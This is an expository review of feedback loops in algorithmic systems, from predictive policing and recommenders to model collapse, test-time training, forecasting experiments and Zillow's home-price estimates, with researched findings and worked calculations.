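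A more serious limit is that the filter corrects for how often officers visit a district but not for how much crime they notice there. If crime is equal in both districts but officers find twice as large a fraction of it in A, the corrected urn will send A two thirds of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discoveries and reports don't track true crime. Testing the solution in a city would require a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police, such as a survey of victims in each district.

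Simulations also disagree about which neighbourhoods get more police. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive models with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many past crimes. The predictive models were more accurate and on average less biased, but their bias grew faster, so they could become the more biased option over a longer period. When trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, PredPol and one of the simpler methods sent more officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the records a city starts with. Semsar and colleagues add that a field trial of one such model compared arrests by race but did not track where patrols concentrated over time.

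### Recommenders that change what people like

In the policing simulations, patrols don't affect how much crime there is, but a recommender may change the tastes it predicts. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represented a user's interest in an item by a number, positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't. The number changes each time she sees the item, partly at random. They call her interest weakly degenerate if the size of the number eventually exceeds any bound, even if it keeps falling back, and strongly degenerate if it eventually exceeds any bound for good.

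Weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling otherwise. Strong degeneracy also requires that single steps are limited in size and that, when interest is far from zero, each step on average moves it further away by at least a fixed amount. When the response is a straight line, the condition for runaway growth is that b is above 1 or below −1.

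A system can meet the weak condition without running away. The rule x(next) = s + 0.5x with normally distributed noise meets it, because a large enough random error can push the estimate in either direction from any point. But over a million rounds, the estimate's largest deviation from equilibrium would be about six times the typical noise of one round.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user who sees five out of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, and averaged the results of 30 runs. The more she likes an item, the more likely she is to click on it. For about half of the items, clicking increases her interest and not clicking reduces it, so her interest runs away. For the other half, clicking reduces her interest, as with a song she gets tired of, and her interest keeps returning towards zero. Jiang and colleagues say that interest in every item goes to an extreme, but for the second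 half this is true only in the weak sense.

A recommender that had access to a simulated user's exact current interests, and always showed her the top five items, drove those interests to extremes faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn from clicks. Random recommendations did so most slowly. As in the housing model, accuracy makes the runaway more likely or faster. Adding small random errors to the perfect predictions sped it up further, because the errors brought up items that reinforced her interests more strongly. Larger errors slowed it down.

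The most effective remedy was to keep adding new items. With a fixed catalogue, the system has to show at least one item infinitely often. When the catalogue grew by five items per step, interests stopped running away under random recommendations and under both learning algorithms, but they still ran away when the system knew the user's interests perfectly. All of this assumes that the thousandth viewing changes interest as much as the first. A platform can't tell from clicks alone whether that is true of real users, because it doesn't observe interest directly.

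### Popularity by luck

Even if tastes never change, feedback can make popularity depend on chance. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2021) simulated 4,000 users and 200 items. A "teacher" model sets the fixed probability that each user would choose each item if offered it. A "student" model, the recommender, estimates these probabilities from past choices. In each of 200 rounds, it offers every user one new item, records the choices and retrains, so every user eventually sees every item. They ran each main setting ten times.

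When the student always offered the item with the highest estimate, an item's popularity halfway through a run poorly predicted how much users really liked it. An item that was popular in one run could be unpopular in another. Both problems were worse when more of the users' choices were unrelated to the items' features.

Much of the luck comes from the starting data. The student begins with 0.1% of all user–item pairs, or about four users per item. If a quarter of all users would choose an item, none of the four will have chosen it in 32% of runs, and two or more will have chosen it in 26%. A student that always follows its estimates offers a lucky item widely and an unlucky one only late, so its estimate for the unlucky item stays wrong for longer.

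Occasionally offering a random item corrected much of this. The student's error fell nearly as low as with entirely random offers, popularity varied less between runs, and users chose more items on average. The random offers supplied independent data, and the benefit of better estimates outweighed the wasted recommendations.

The instability in this simulation is temporary by design. Every user eventually sees every item, and the order doesn't affect their choices, so the advantage of early luck disappears by round 200. On a real platform, most users never see most items and may choose items because they are popular, so the advantage could last much longer. Burghardt and Lerman used synthetic users because ordinary platform data don't show what people would have done with items they were never offered.

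### When the measured error vanishes

*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) studies how repeated learning changes the whole distribution of a model's errors. One of its illustrations is a house-price model that learns from purchases it recommended. In the experiments, usage is the probability that a new training record follows the model's prediction instead of the true outcome. Such a record equals the prediction plus a random error, whose variance is a parameter called adherence times the model's current squared error. Despite the name, higher adherence means that people follow the prediction less closely. They copy it exactly at 0 and follow it loosely at 3.

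Their main theorem gives conditions for two limits. In one, the errors all shrink to zero, and their distribution becomes a Dirac delta function, which is concentrated at a single point. In the other, which they call the zero distribution, the errors spread out so far that any finite range contains almost none of them.

A rough calculation shows when to expect each. Let V be the variance of the measured error, V₀ its value in untouched data, p the usage and a the adherence. If the model's predictions otherwise stay the same, then

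V(next) = (1 − p)V₀ + p·a·V

The one-number rule applies again, with b = p·a. When p·a is below 1, the variance settles at (1 − p)V₀/(1 − p·a), which is zero only if p = 1. When p·a is above 1, the variance grows without limit.

The experiments fit this pattern. Veprikov and colleagues trained linear regression models on 2,000 synthetic records with ten features each, and ran each experiment ten times. In one design, new records gradually replaced old ones in a window of 600. In the other, they replaced records in the full set for up to 30,000 steps. The errors collapsed towards zero with a usage of 1 and an adherence of 0, but spread out when the adherence was 3. They hardly changed with a usage of 0.1 and an adherence of 0.9, for which the formula gives a final variance of 99% of V₀. The results were similar on a second data set with a curved relationship.

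An inaccurate model can have zero error here because the records follow its predictions, as they do under total reliance in Malik and Manzoor's model. If the first model values every house 5% too high, later models will too, and even sales held back for testing will show no error. So if a company's error falls while more people use its estimates, it can't tell from the error alone whether the model has improved or sale prices have just moved toward the estimates.

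Veprikov and colleagues noticed one possible warning sign in the errors, which were normally distributed at first but stopped being so as copied records mixed with real ones. It is unclear whether this change would be visible in real sales, whose errors may never have been normal. They kept usage and adherence constant during each run, but acknowledge that real users' adherence may change over time or with the model's predictions. A company would need to measure usage and adherence to tell which limit it was heading for.

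### A tutor that underestimates its pupils

In the last simulation, errors affect only some of the people in the loop. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) models an AI tutor that marks written answers, estimates each learner's ability and picks exercises to match. For learners whose English is non-standard, the tutor marks a fraction of correct answers as wrong. Ability and difficulty are both on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, learners improve only if an exercise's difficulty is within 0.12 of their ability, and otherwise slowly forget.

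An exercise that matches a learner's ability gives her a 50% chance of success, so the tutor in effect aims for a 50% success rate. If it wrongly rejects 5% of her correct answers, it records only 47.5% and makes the exercises easier. It stops when she answers 52.6% of them correctly, because it then records 50%. In the model, the tutor's estimate reaches this stable equilibrium when the exercises are 0.15 below her ability, which is too easy for her to learn from.

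At the critical error rate, the exercises are exactly 0.12 below her ability, and she succeeds 52.1% of the time. This rate is 1 − 0.500/0.521, or about 4.0%. It is low because difficulty has little effect on success in this model, so the tutor has to make exercises much easier to offset a small marking error. If success depended on difficulty about three times as strongly, as in one of the paper's other settings, the critical rate would be 10.7%.

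The main simulation had 10,000 learners, a fifth of them affected, who each did 100 exercises. Learning now fell off smoothly as exercises became too easy, which raises the threshold to about 8.2%, according to the paper. Average ability started at 0.5 in both groups, and unaffected learners reached 0.922 without ability probes.

| Correct answers marked wrong | Gap in final ability | Gap with ability probes |
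|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| 5% | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.089 | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.147 | 0.024 |
| 30% | 0.306 | 0.089 |

The gap grows somewhat faster at higher error rates, but there is no jump near either threshold. Even at a 30% error rate, affected learners improved on average, to 0.616, although the simple version predicts decline. With a neural network in place of the tutor's basic estimator, a gap in ability appeared only once the error rate reached about 15%, but affected learners still got easier exercises at lower rates.

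The tutor gives a probe, a slightly harder exercise, when its estimate of a learner's level has been well below the class's typical level for five exercises in a row. If the learner passes, the tutor raises its estimate to the level of the probe. Giving random exercises 10% of the time instead left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.035 for an error rate of 5%.

The probes' success depends heavily on the model, though. They raised the final ability of unaffected learners from 0.922 to 0.975, a larger gain than the gap they were meant to close, because the basic estimator lagged behind everyone's progress. A single probe is also a weak test, since a learner whose ability is 0.3 below its difficulty passes 45% of the time and one 0.3 above it passes 55%. Because a pass always raises a low estimate, the probes work partly by pushing estimates up regardless of ability. They also work less well if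 marking errors affect the whole class, because comparing a learner with classmates is then uninformative. Triggering them by a fixed difficulty level instead left a gap of 0.025 at an error rate of 5%. Frustration matters less in the simulation. The gap was only 0.008 even when learners learned nothing for five exercises after each failed probe and the tutor also lowered its estimate.

The 5% error rate has only limited empirical support. Kamalov and colleagues had three small language models grade 40 correct answers, each written once in standard English and once with typical second-language errors. One model rejected two of the 40 second-language versions and none of the standard ones, and the other two models accepted everything. The effect of exercise difficulty on learning is assumed throughout. Logs from tutoring platforms could show whether learners with non-standard English move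 on to harder exercises more slowly than others with the same ability. Testing whether the easier exercises hold them back would require an experiment that assigns difficulty at random.

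## Experiments: retrained models and human forecasters

In an experiment, unlike a simulation, real people or real models produce at least one of the responses in the loop. Most experiments on models have used text or images from one model as training examples for the next.

### Models trained on earlier models' output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They divided the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained a second model on these continuations. The second model wrote the training text for a third, and so on for at least nine generations. They ran each experiment five times.

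The experiment measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real text had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later models learned only from generated text, their performance worsened, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", presumably added to the original 34. If each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the loss was minor. Without real text, the output eventually became absurd. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

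Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses the rare cases, and in the late stage its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. The main cause is sampling error. If a word makes up one in 10,000 tokens and each generation learns from 10,000 tokens, there is a 37% chance that the first generated text doesn't contain the word. A model that learns from that text and copies its frequencies exactly will never use the word, so no later model can learn it. Over enough generations, every word but one disappears this way. The police department's urn likewise can't regain a colour once it loses the last ball of that colour.

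Measurements such as heights lose their variety more gradually. Suppose a learner fits a normal distribution to 100 numbers, draws 100 new numbers from it, fits again and repeats. Each new variance is the old one times a random factor that averages 1, so the variance almost certainly shrinks towards zero, as the gaps between the advertiser's campaigns did. Larger samples delay the collapse but don't prevent it. The variance typically halves about every 70 rounds with 100 numbers, and about every 700 with 1,000.

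Other errors can add to the sampling error. A model may be too simple to represent the data, or the training procedure may favour some solutions over others. In this experiment, the method of generating text probably contributed too. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search leaves out rare text even when there is no sampling error, so the experiment can't show how much damage finite samples did alone. To check whether repetitive text was the cause, they penalised repeated phrases, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

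Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found similar damage in image models that they trained from scratch in each generation. In one experiment, the first model learned from 70,000 photographs of faces, and later models learned only from generated faces. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the first generated images grew stronger with each generation and was obvious by the fifth. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, the digits were illegible by the tenth generation.

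They also tested the effect of what they call sampling bias. People who generate images often accept less variety to get better quality, either by picking the best images or by setting the model to stay close to typical examples. With this bias, the digits remained legible, but by the tenth generation the model was producing almost the same ten digits every time. Checking only whether each image looked realistic would have missed this loss of variety.

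### Keeping the original data

Alemohammad and colleagues then kept all the real faces in every training set and added generated ones. Quality and variety still fell over six generations, though more slowly, and the researchers concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline. They avoided the decline only when they gave each generation enough new real data.

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, reached a different conclusion about fixed data. They proved that retraining returns to the best available model if it starts close enough to that model and the training set contains enough real data. Let r be the number of synthetic examples for each real one. If the model is flexible enough to match the real distribution exactly, and there is no sampling error, each round multiplies the distance from the best model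 by at most r/(1 − r), which is below 1 when r is below ½. For a less flexible model, the proof requires a lower r. They did not show that r must be this low for retraining to be stable. With finite samples, the model stays near the best one instead of reaching it, as in any stable loop with sampling error.

Bertrand and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned image models on all the real images plus some generated ones. With 50,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, a diffusion model remained stable even when there were as many generated images as real ones. With 70,000 faces, it was stable only when r was below about ½. Every model deteriorated when it learned from generated images alone. Bertrand and colleagues continued training the previous model each time, whereas Alemohammad and colleagues started from scratch, which may explain some of the disagreement.

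In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that developers don't usually throw old data away. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion, presumably with a growing amount of machine-written text. The researchers therefore compared replacing the previous training data with the latest model's output and adding that output to all the earlier data.

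They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even the "real" data were therefore synthetic, but they could still serve as a fixed standard. The table gives the loss on stories from the original collection. An increase of 0.69 in loss means the model gives the correct next token half the probability, on average.

| Model | First model | Fourth, adding data | Fourth, replacing data | Tenth, replacing data |
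|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, with less random output | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

Making the output less random, a form of sampling bias, made the collapse far worse when new data replaced old but made almost no difference when the data accumulated.

Models in the accumulating design also had more data to learn from, which could have explained their advantage. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave the smallest model an equally large training set made up entirely of the latest model's output. Its loss at the fourth generation was 2.18, better than 2.39 but still much worse than at the start, so keeping the old data helped in itself.

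The results were less clear for images. Models trained on celebrities' faces ended up generating a single face when new data replaced old. Keeping the old data alongside the new greatly slowed the decline, but the error kept rising and details such as glasses became rare. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier image experiment in which quality fell quickly even though old data was kept. Each round of that experiment added twice as many synthetic images as the collection already contained.

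### Why accumulation limits the damage

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference using a simple case in which each model fits a linear relationship to data that the previous model generated. The same reasoning applies to a single number x. When new data replace old, each estimate is the previous one plus a new sampling error. This is the random walk at b = 1 with no stable signal, so after n models the error variance is n times that of the first.

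When the data accumulate, the batch added in round i makes up 1/i of the collection, so its sampling error moves the estimate by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. If the developer instead discards the old data but generates a larger set each time, the added variance falls only as 1/i, and the sum grows without bound. The table shows the error variance as a multiple of the first model's.

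| Number of models | Replacing data | Replacing with a growing synthetic set | Accumulating data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

Accumulating data makes the estimate harder to move with each round, so the errors of the first few rounds become permanent. This is acceptable if the first model was good, because the final error variance is at most 64% higher than the first model's.

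The dispute over fixed real data is partly about definitions. Alemohammad and colleagues say that a loop has gone "MAD" if the expected distance from the real data keeps growing, even if the growth levels off. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call it collapse only if the error grows without limit. The results in the last column of the table meet only the first definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also re-examined the plot of the earlier face experiment, in which the synthetic data had accumulated, and argued that its error was levelling off at a fairly low value.

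The calculation covers only sampling error. A model that can't represent glasses properly makes the same mistake in every batch, so the mistakes don't average out. This could be why accumulation worked less well for faces than for children's stories.

### What new real data can repair

If the collection starts out flawed, only new real data can correct it. Hardt calculated how quickly this happens, treating the real data as the stable signal and the model's own output as the feedback. A fraction λ of each new training set is synthetic, and the rest is new real data. Given unlimited data, the next model reproduces this mixture exactly, so each round multiplies the model's distance from the real distribution by λ.

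With λ = 0.9, 35% of the distance remains after 10 rounds and 1% after 44. If a model has completely lost a word, the word returns at 10% of its correct frequency in the first round, 19% in the second and 27% in the third. The distance still falls to zero if the share of real data declines slowly over time, as in ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. If the share declines faster, as in ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original distance remains forever.

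Correction is much slower when each new batch is added to all the old data. If a tenth of each new batch is real, the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/t^0.1, where t is the number of rounds. As with averaging at b = 0.9, each further halving of the distance multiplies the number of rounds by about a thousand. When the initial collection is the size of one batch, about 70% of the original distance remains after 44 rounds. The old data that protects a good model from new errors therefore also slows the correction of a bad one.

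Hardt's formulas can't describe the collapse that Shumailov and colleagues observed, because they leave out its causes, which are finite samples and flaws in the models. At λ = 1, when all the data are synthetic, the formulas multiply the distance by 1 in every round, so the model never changes. With unlimited data, every rare word appears in the generated text at exactly the frequency the model gives it.

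If sampling adds a variance of v to an estimated average in each round, the long-run variance at λ = 0.9 is 5.26v, as for any other loop with b = 0.9. Using only the real tenth of each batch would give a variance of 10v. The synthetic data improve the estimate here because they carry some information from earlier real samples. In simulations with normal distributions, Alemohammad and colleagues also found that, without sampling bias, synthetic data always helped as long as new real data arrived in every round.

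Sampling bias changes this. In one of their simulations, each training set had 100 real numbers and 900 synthetic ones, and the learner drew the synthetic numbers with 20% less variance than its model had. If the true variance is 1 and V is the model's variance, then apart from sampling error V settles where

V = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8V

which is 0.36. The loop has turned a 20% loss of variance per round into a permanent loss of 64%. Larger batches don't help, because the loss isn't a sampling error. This explains another of their findings, that developers with more real data can tolerate a smaller proportion of biased synthetic data. They have less sampling error for the synthetic data to reduce, while the harm from the bias is as large as before.

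### A model that learns while it writes

In the experiments so far, output feeds back into training once per generation. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) studies language models that change some of their own weights while in use, a method called test-time training. After each chunk of 1,024 tokens, the model takes a training step on that chunk, so it can retain information after the text has left its working memory. If the model wrote the chunk itself, the step also changes what it will write next.

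Each run began with 8 chunks from a real book. The model then wrote 105 chunks, and the researchers interrupted it 15 times to test how well it predicted other passages of human writing. They compared it with an identical model that read its own text in the same way but discarded what it learned. By the end, the loss on human writing had risen more in the model that kept its updates. The difference was 3.01 for a model labelled 125 million parameters, 6.00 for one with 760 million and 0.40 for one with 3 billion. A difference of 3.01 means the model gave the correct token, on average, about a twentieth of the probability that the comparison model gave it.

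The two models stayed close together for the first 16 chunks. An earlier evaluation of the method covered only 16 chunks, so it was too short to reveal the problem.

Luo and colleagues designed three comparisons to find out what caused the damage. In the first, called fixed generation, a frozen copy of the original model wrote all the chunks and a separate model learned from them. The learner still trained on machine-written text after every chunk, but what it learned couldn't affect later text. The extra loss fell from 3.01 to 0.05 in the smallest model and from 6.00 to 0.07 in the middle one, so most of the damage depended on the feedback. The size of the updates doesn't explain the result, because the small model's weights moved further from their starting point under fixed generation than in the closed loop.

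The second comparison, recorded replay, isolated the damage that bad text does once it exists. The researchers saved text from a closed loop that had already deteriorated and gave it to another copy of the small model. Reading the text without learning from it raised the loss on human writing by 1.61, while reading and learning from it raised the loss by 3.87. The difference of 2.27 is the harm stored in the weights. Learning can't have caused this difference by changing the text, because the text was identical in both cases. For the largest model, the stored harm was 0.19.

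The third comparison used two copies of the small model, made just before a training step. One copy kept the update and the other discarded it. Keeping the update made the model better at predicting the chunk it had just learned from but worse at predicting the next human passage. In the closed loop, the average harm from one update rose from 0.006 early in the run to 0.113 late in it, compared with only 0.002 under fixed generation. The loop therefore produces worse text and also makes each further update more harmful. A developer who watched only the loss on the training text would see an improvement at every step, just as a property site's measured error falls when sellers follow its estimates.

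The averages hide large differences between runs. Luo and colleagues measured the harm done by learning from eight chunks at a time. Late in a run, the average was 0.75 but the median was only 0.006, and all the values above 0.5 came from four of the 24 recorded texts. Most texts did little harm, but a few that had gone wrong kept doing damage, as one would expect if runaway starts with an accident that the loop then reinforces.

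Real text could interrupt the process. When the researchers replaced 11 of the 105 generated chunks with evenly spaced real ones, 37% of the harm remained, and with 21 replacements, 7% remained. Spacing mattered as much as amount. Replacing 33 chunks at even intervals left 6% of the harm, while replacing 33 in bursts left about 60%, because the model could write up to 12 chunks in a row without a correction.

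They also tried testing each update on independent human text and keeping it only if the loss did not rise. The resulting model did not clearly differ from one that discarded every update, partly because the test rejected nearly all of them, accepting 22 of 936 in the small model. The test did not block all learning, since it accepted 89 of 113 updates on a stream of real text.

The effect also appeared in Qwen3-4B, a standard language model not designed for test-time training. Luo and colleagues applied ordinary training steps to it and got an extra loss of 1.23. With steps a tenth as large, they found no clear effect. The main comparison used only six books with five random seeds each, and the damage did not vary regularly with model size, so the figures aren't a sound basis for predicting how a much larger model would behave. But unlike field data on house prices, the experiment allows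 a direct comparison of the same learner with and without the feedback.

### People who forecast the prices they create

Economists have run similar experiments with human learners for more than twenty years. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants repeatedly predict a price in an artificial market and earn more for accurate predictions. A computer calculates the price from their average forecast, so the participants jointly cause the price they are predicting.

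*Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004) describes such an experiment with 78 participants in Amsterdam, divided into 13 markets of six. Some markets represented a commodity with negative feedback, like the farmers' market in Bray's model. The others represented an asset that speculators buy when they expect its price to rise, and their buying drives the price up.

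*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) found that prices quickly converged to equilibrium under negative feedback, while large swings and lasting departures from the equilibrium price were likely under positive feedback.

This is consistent with the rule that stability depends on whether b lies between −1 and 1, whatever its sign, because the speed of convergence also depends on how people forecast. If everyone repeated the last price as their forecast, a market with b = 0.95 and one with b = −0.95 would converge equally fast. But suppose they move their forecast halfway from its old value to the latest price, like a learning algorithm that takes constant steps. Each round then multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 − (1 − b)/2. This is 0.975 when b is 0.95 and 0.025 when b is −0.95, so the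 error takes about 27 rounds to halve under positive feedback but nearly disappears in one round under negative feedback.

People may also follow trends. Suppose that the equilibrium is 100, the last two prices were 90 and 91, and everyone expects the latest change to repeat. With b = 0.95, the forecast is 92 and the price is 92.4. The next prices are 94.1, 96.0, 98.1 and 100.1, and the price keeps rising to 107.4 before it falls. No forecast misses by more than about 0.4, although the price is up to 10 away from equilibrium, so participants who earn money for accuracy have little reason to stop following the trend. With b = −0.95, the same forecast of 92 produces a price of 107.6, so trend-followers lose money immediately and have a strong reason to try something else.

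Bao and Hommes (2019), in *When speculators meet suppliers*, varied the strength of the feedback in an experimental housing market. Speculation creates positive feedback, but rising prices lead builders to put up more houses, which pushes prices down. Without this response from builders, the markets had large bubbles and crashes because participants came to share the same trend-following forecasts. When supply responded strongly enough to offset the speculation, the markets stabilised.

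The trend-following example shows why a moderate reduction in b can be enough. If everyone expects the last change to repeat, the swings shrink by a factor of √b per round, so they take 27 rounds to halve at b = 0.95 and only four at b = 0.7. If everyone expects 1.1 times the last change, the swings grow at b = 0.95 but still die out at b = 0.7. A value of b below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a stable market, because stability also depends on how people forecast.

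*Bubble Formation and (In)Efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and Optimise Experiments*, by Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz, compares forecasting tasks with markets where people trade. Some participants submitted forecasts, others chose how much to trade, and others did both. In all three versions, prices departed from the asset's fundamental value, which is what its expected dividends are worth. The departures were larger when people traded, and some bubbles reached three times the fundamental value, so the simple forecasting task understated the instability in these experiments.

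These markets had no algorithm that learned from the prices. They are still relevant to Zillow's loop because Zillow's estimates also depend on recent prices and can lead many people to make the same error at once.

### Bias that passes between people and AI

People can also learn from a model that learned from people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in total. Interacting with a biased AI system made people's judgements more biased, and significantly more so than interacting with other people did. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference partly to the AI systems, which amplified the biases they had learned, and partly to how people perceive AI. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI influenced them.

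Bias can grow when an AI system amplifies it and people trust the system's judgements. Suppose that an AI system increases the bias in its training data by half, and that people who use it move a fifth of the way from their own judgement towards the AI's. An initial bias of 10 becomes 15 in the AI, and people's bias then rises to 11. If developers train the next system on the new judgements, and this cycle repeats, the bias grows by 10% a round and doubles in a little over seven rounds. If the AI only reproduced people's bias, the bias would not grow, however much they trusted the system.

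These numbers are invented, and people also have other evidence about the faces they judge or the people they assess. If that evidence removed more than about 9% of the bias in each round, the bias in this example would fade. An experiment that measured only the AI's influence therefore couldn't establish whether the loop would run away.

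## Observation: what deployed systems show

To tell whether a real loop is stable, researchers have to measure how much the system's output changes people's behaviour and how much that behaviour changes the next output. In the one-number rule, b is the product of these two effects. If a 1% higher estimate raises sale prices by 0.5%, and 1% higher sale prices raise the next estimate by 0.8%, then b is 0.4. Researchers have come closest to measuring both effects in Zillow's loop.

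### Zillow's estimates in three cities

For *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, Runshan Fu, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu copied the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Their main sample is the 38,491 homes that went up for sale. The copied pages include the Zestimates (Zillow's estimates of home values) that visitors saw at the time. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on Zillow's history graph, which applies the current algorithm to old data and so can show figures that no seller saw.

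A home with a high Zestimate usually gets a high listing price, but the quality of the home could explain both. To isolate the effect of the estimate, the researchers used three updates that Zillow made to its algorithm in April, June and October 2019. Suppose an update makes the algorithm add more for a third bathroom. Owners of three-bathroom homes then see a higher estimate overnight, although their homes haven't changed. If their listing prices rise compared with those of other homes, the estimate is the likely cause. The method assumes that people don't independently start to value a third bathroom more at the same time.

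In the first of the loop's four stages, the owner chooses a listing price. A 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the listing price by 0.733%, so an extra $4,000 on the estimate for a $400,000 home added about $2,900 to the listing price. Among homes listed within about a month of an update, where the assumption is safest, the effect was 0.579%.

Zillow then revises its estimate after seeing the listing price, as the company says. The size of this second effect is less certain. Fu and colleagues compared homes whose pages they had copied one day before listing with homes whose pages they had copied one day after. A 1% higher listing price was associated with a Zestimate that was 0.539% higher the day before listing and 0.565% higher the day after. Most of the association therefore existed before Zillow could have seen the listing price, yet in their simulation they treat the whole 0.565%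 as the effect of that price.

In the third stage, buyers see both figures. For a given listing price, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.081%, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.16%. This result comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas doesn't require owners to disclose sale prices. When the researchers left out the June update, the estimated effect fell to 0.054%, small enough that it could be due to chance. They found no clear effect on whether a home sold or how quickly.

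Finally, the Zestimate moves towards the sale price, and Zillow uses listing and sale prices to value similar homes nearby.

### Why disturbances faded

Fu and colleagues put these effects into a simulation of 10,000 comparable homes, each worth 100. After 20 weeks without disturbances, they added a random error, averaging 20, to every Zestimate. Listing prices jumped more than sale prices, and both returned to normal after about 60 weeks. When they disturbed one week's sale prices instead, recovery took about 20 weeks.

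The main reason is that every effect is below 1. If Zillow based new estimates only on new listing prices, b would be 0.733, and a 20% error would shrink to 14.7%, 10.7% and 7.9% over the first three rounds and fall below 1% in the tenth. Averaging also helps when the error affects only one home, because many others dilute it and errors in opposite directions cancel, but it doesn't help when all the estimates are too high. Zillow also seems to hide some estimates that are far from the listing price, and adding this to the simulation made prices recover faster.

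In the simulation, however, sale prices respond to the revised Zestimate but not to the listing price, even though a 1% higher listing price went with a 0.939% higher sale price in the data. As a result, a 1% higher Zestimate adds only about 0.11% to a simulated sale price. If sale prices also responded to the listing price, it would add about 0.8%, though this figure is rough because some of what makes owners ask for more also makes buyers pay more.

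A one-time disturbance would still fade at b = 0.8, but a lasting flaw would cause a much larger error than at b = 0.11. If a flaw in Zillow's records added 1% to every estimate at each retraining, and new estimates followed sale prices exactly, the error would eventually settle at about 1.1% at b = 0.11 and 5% at b = 0.8. The simulation tested only one-time disturbances.

### The test with the pandemic

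Fu and colleagues ran a test on real prices using the declaration of a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020. Owners who listed their homes in the four weeks before the declaration but found a buyer only afterwards had set their prices without knowing what was coming, so the ratio of sale price to listing price for these homes shows how demand changed in each zip code. To measure each zip code's shock, the researchers adjusted this ratio for the features of the homes and the area and subtracted the zip code's usual level in 2019. They then compared homes listed later in zip codes with positive and negative shocks. If the loop sustained disturbances, the gap between the two groups should have lasted or grown.

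| Homes listed in 2020 | Gap in Zestimate before listing | Gap in listing price | Gap in sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | 5.6% | 1.6% | −1.5% |
| May–June | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| July–August | 4.5% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| September–October | 2.1% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| November–December | 4.0% | 2.3% | −2.7% |

The gaps in listing and sale prices rose and then shrank, as in the simulation. The gap in Zestimates is harder to interpret because by the end of the year it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but at 4.0% it was nearly as large as in the summer. The standard errors are two to three percentage points, so the test rules out a gap that kept growing quickly but not one that lasted for months.

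The researchers note that their measure may have picked up some lasting changes in what buyers wanted. Those changes would have kept the gap open, so the narrowing is, if anything, stronger evidence that disturbances fade. The test shows that the recovery mostly happened, but it can't show whether the loop slowed the recovery because it has no comparison group of markets without Zestimates.

### Errors that all push upwards

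In *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024) object that the simulation lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. They argue that sellers' strategic behaviour could make all the errors push prices up.

Suppose a house has land worth $200,000 and a building worth $300,000. If the algorithm values the building at $290,000, it displays $490,000, but buyers who visit can see what the house is worth and pay $500,000. The algorithm attributes the extra $10,000 to a rise in the location's value and adds it to the neighbours' estimates. If it instead values the building at $310,000, the owner asks for the displayed $510,000 and gets it. A neighbour with an identical house, which the algorithm has valued correctly at $500,000, now asks for $510,000 too. That sale price is above the algorithm's estimate, so the algorithm again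 raises the value of the location. The next sales repeat the process, so in the one-number rule b is 1, s is positive and prices drift upwards without limit.

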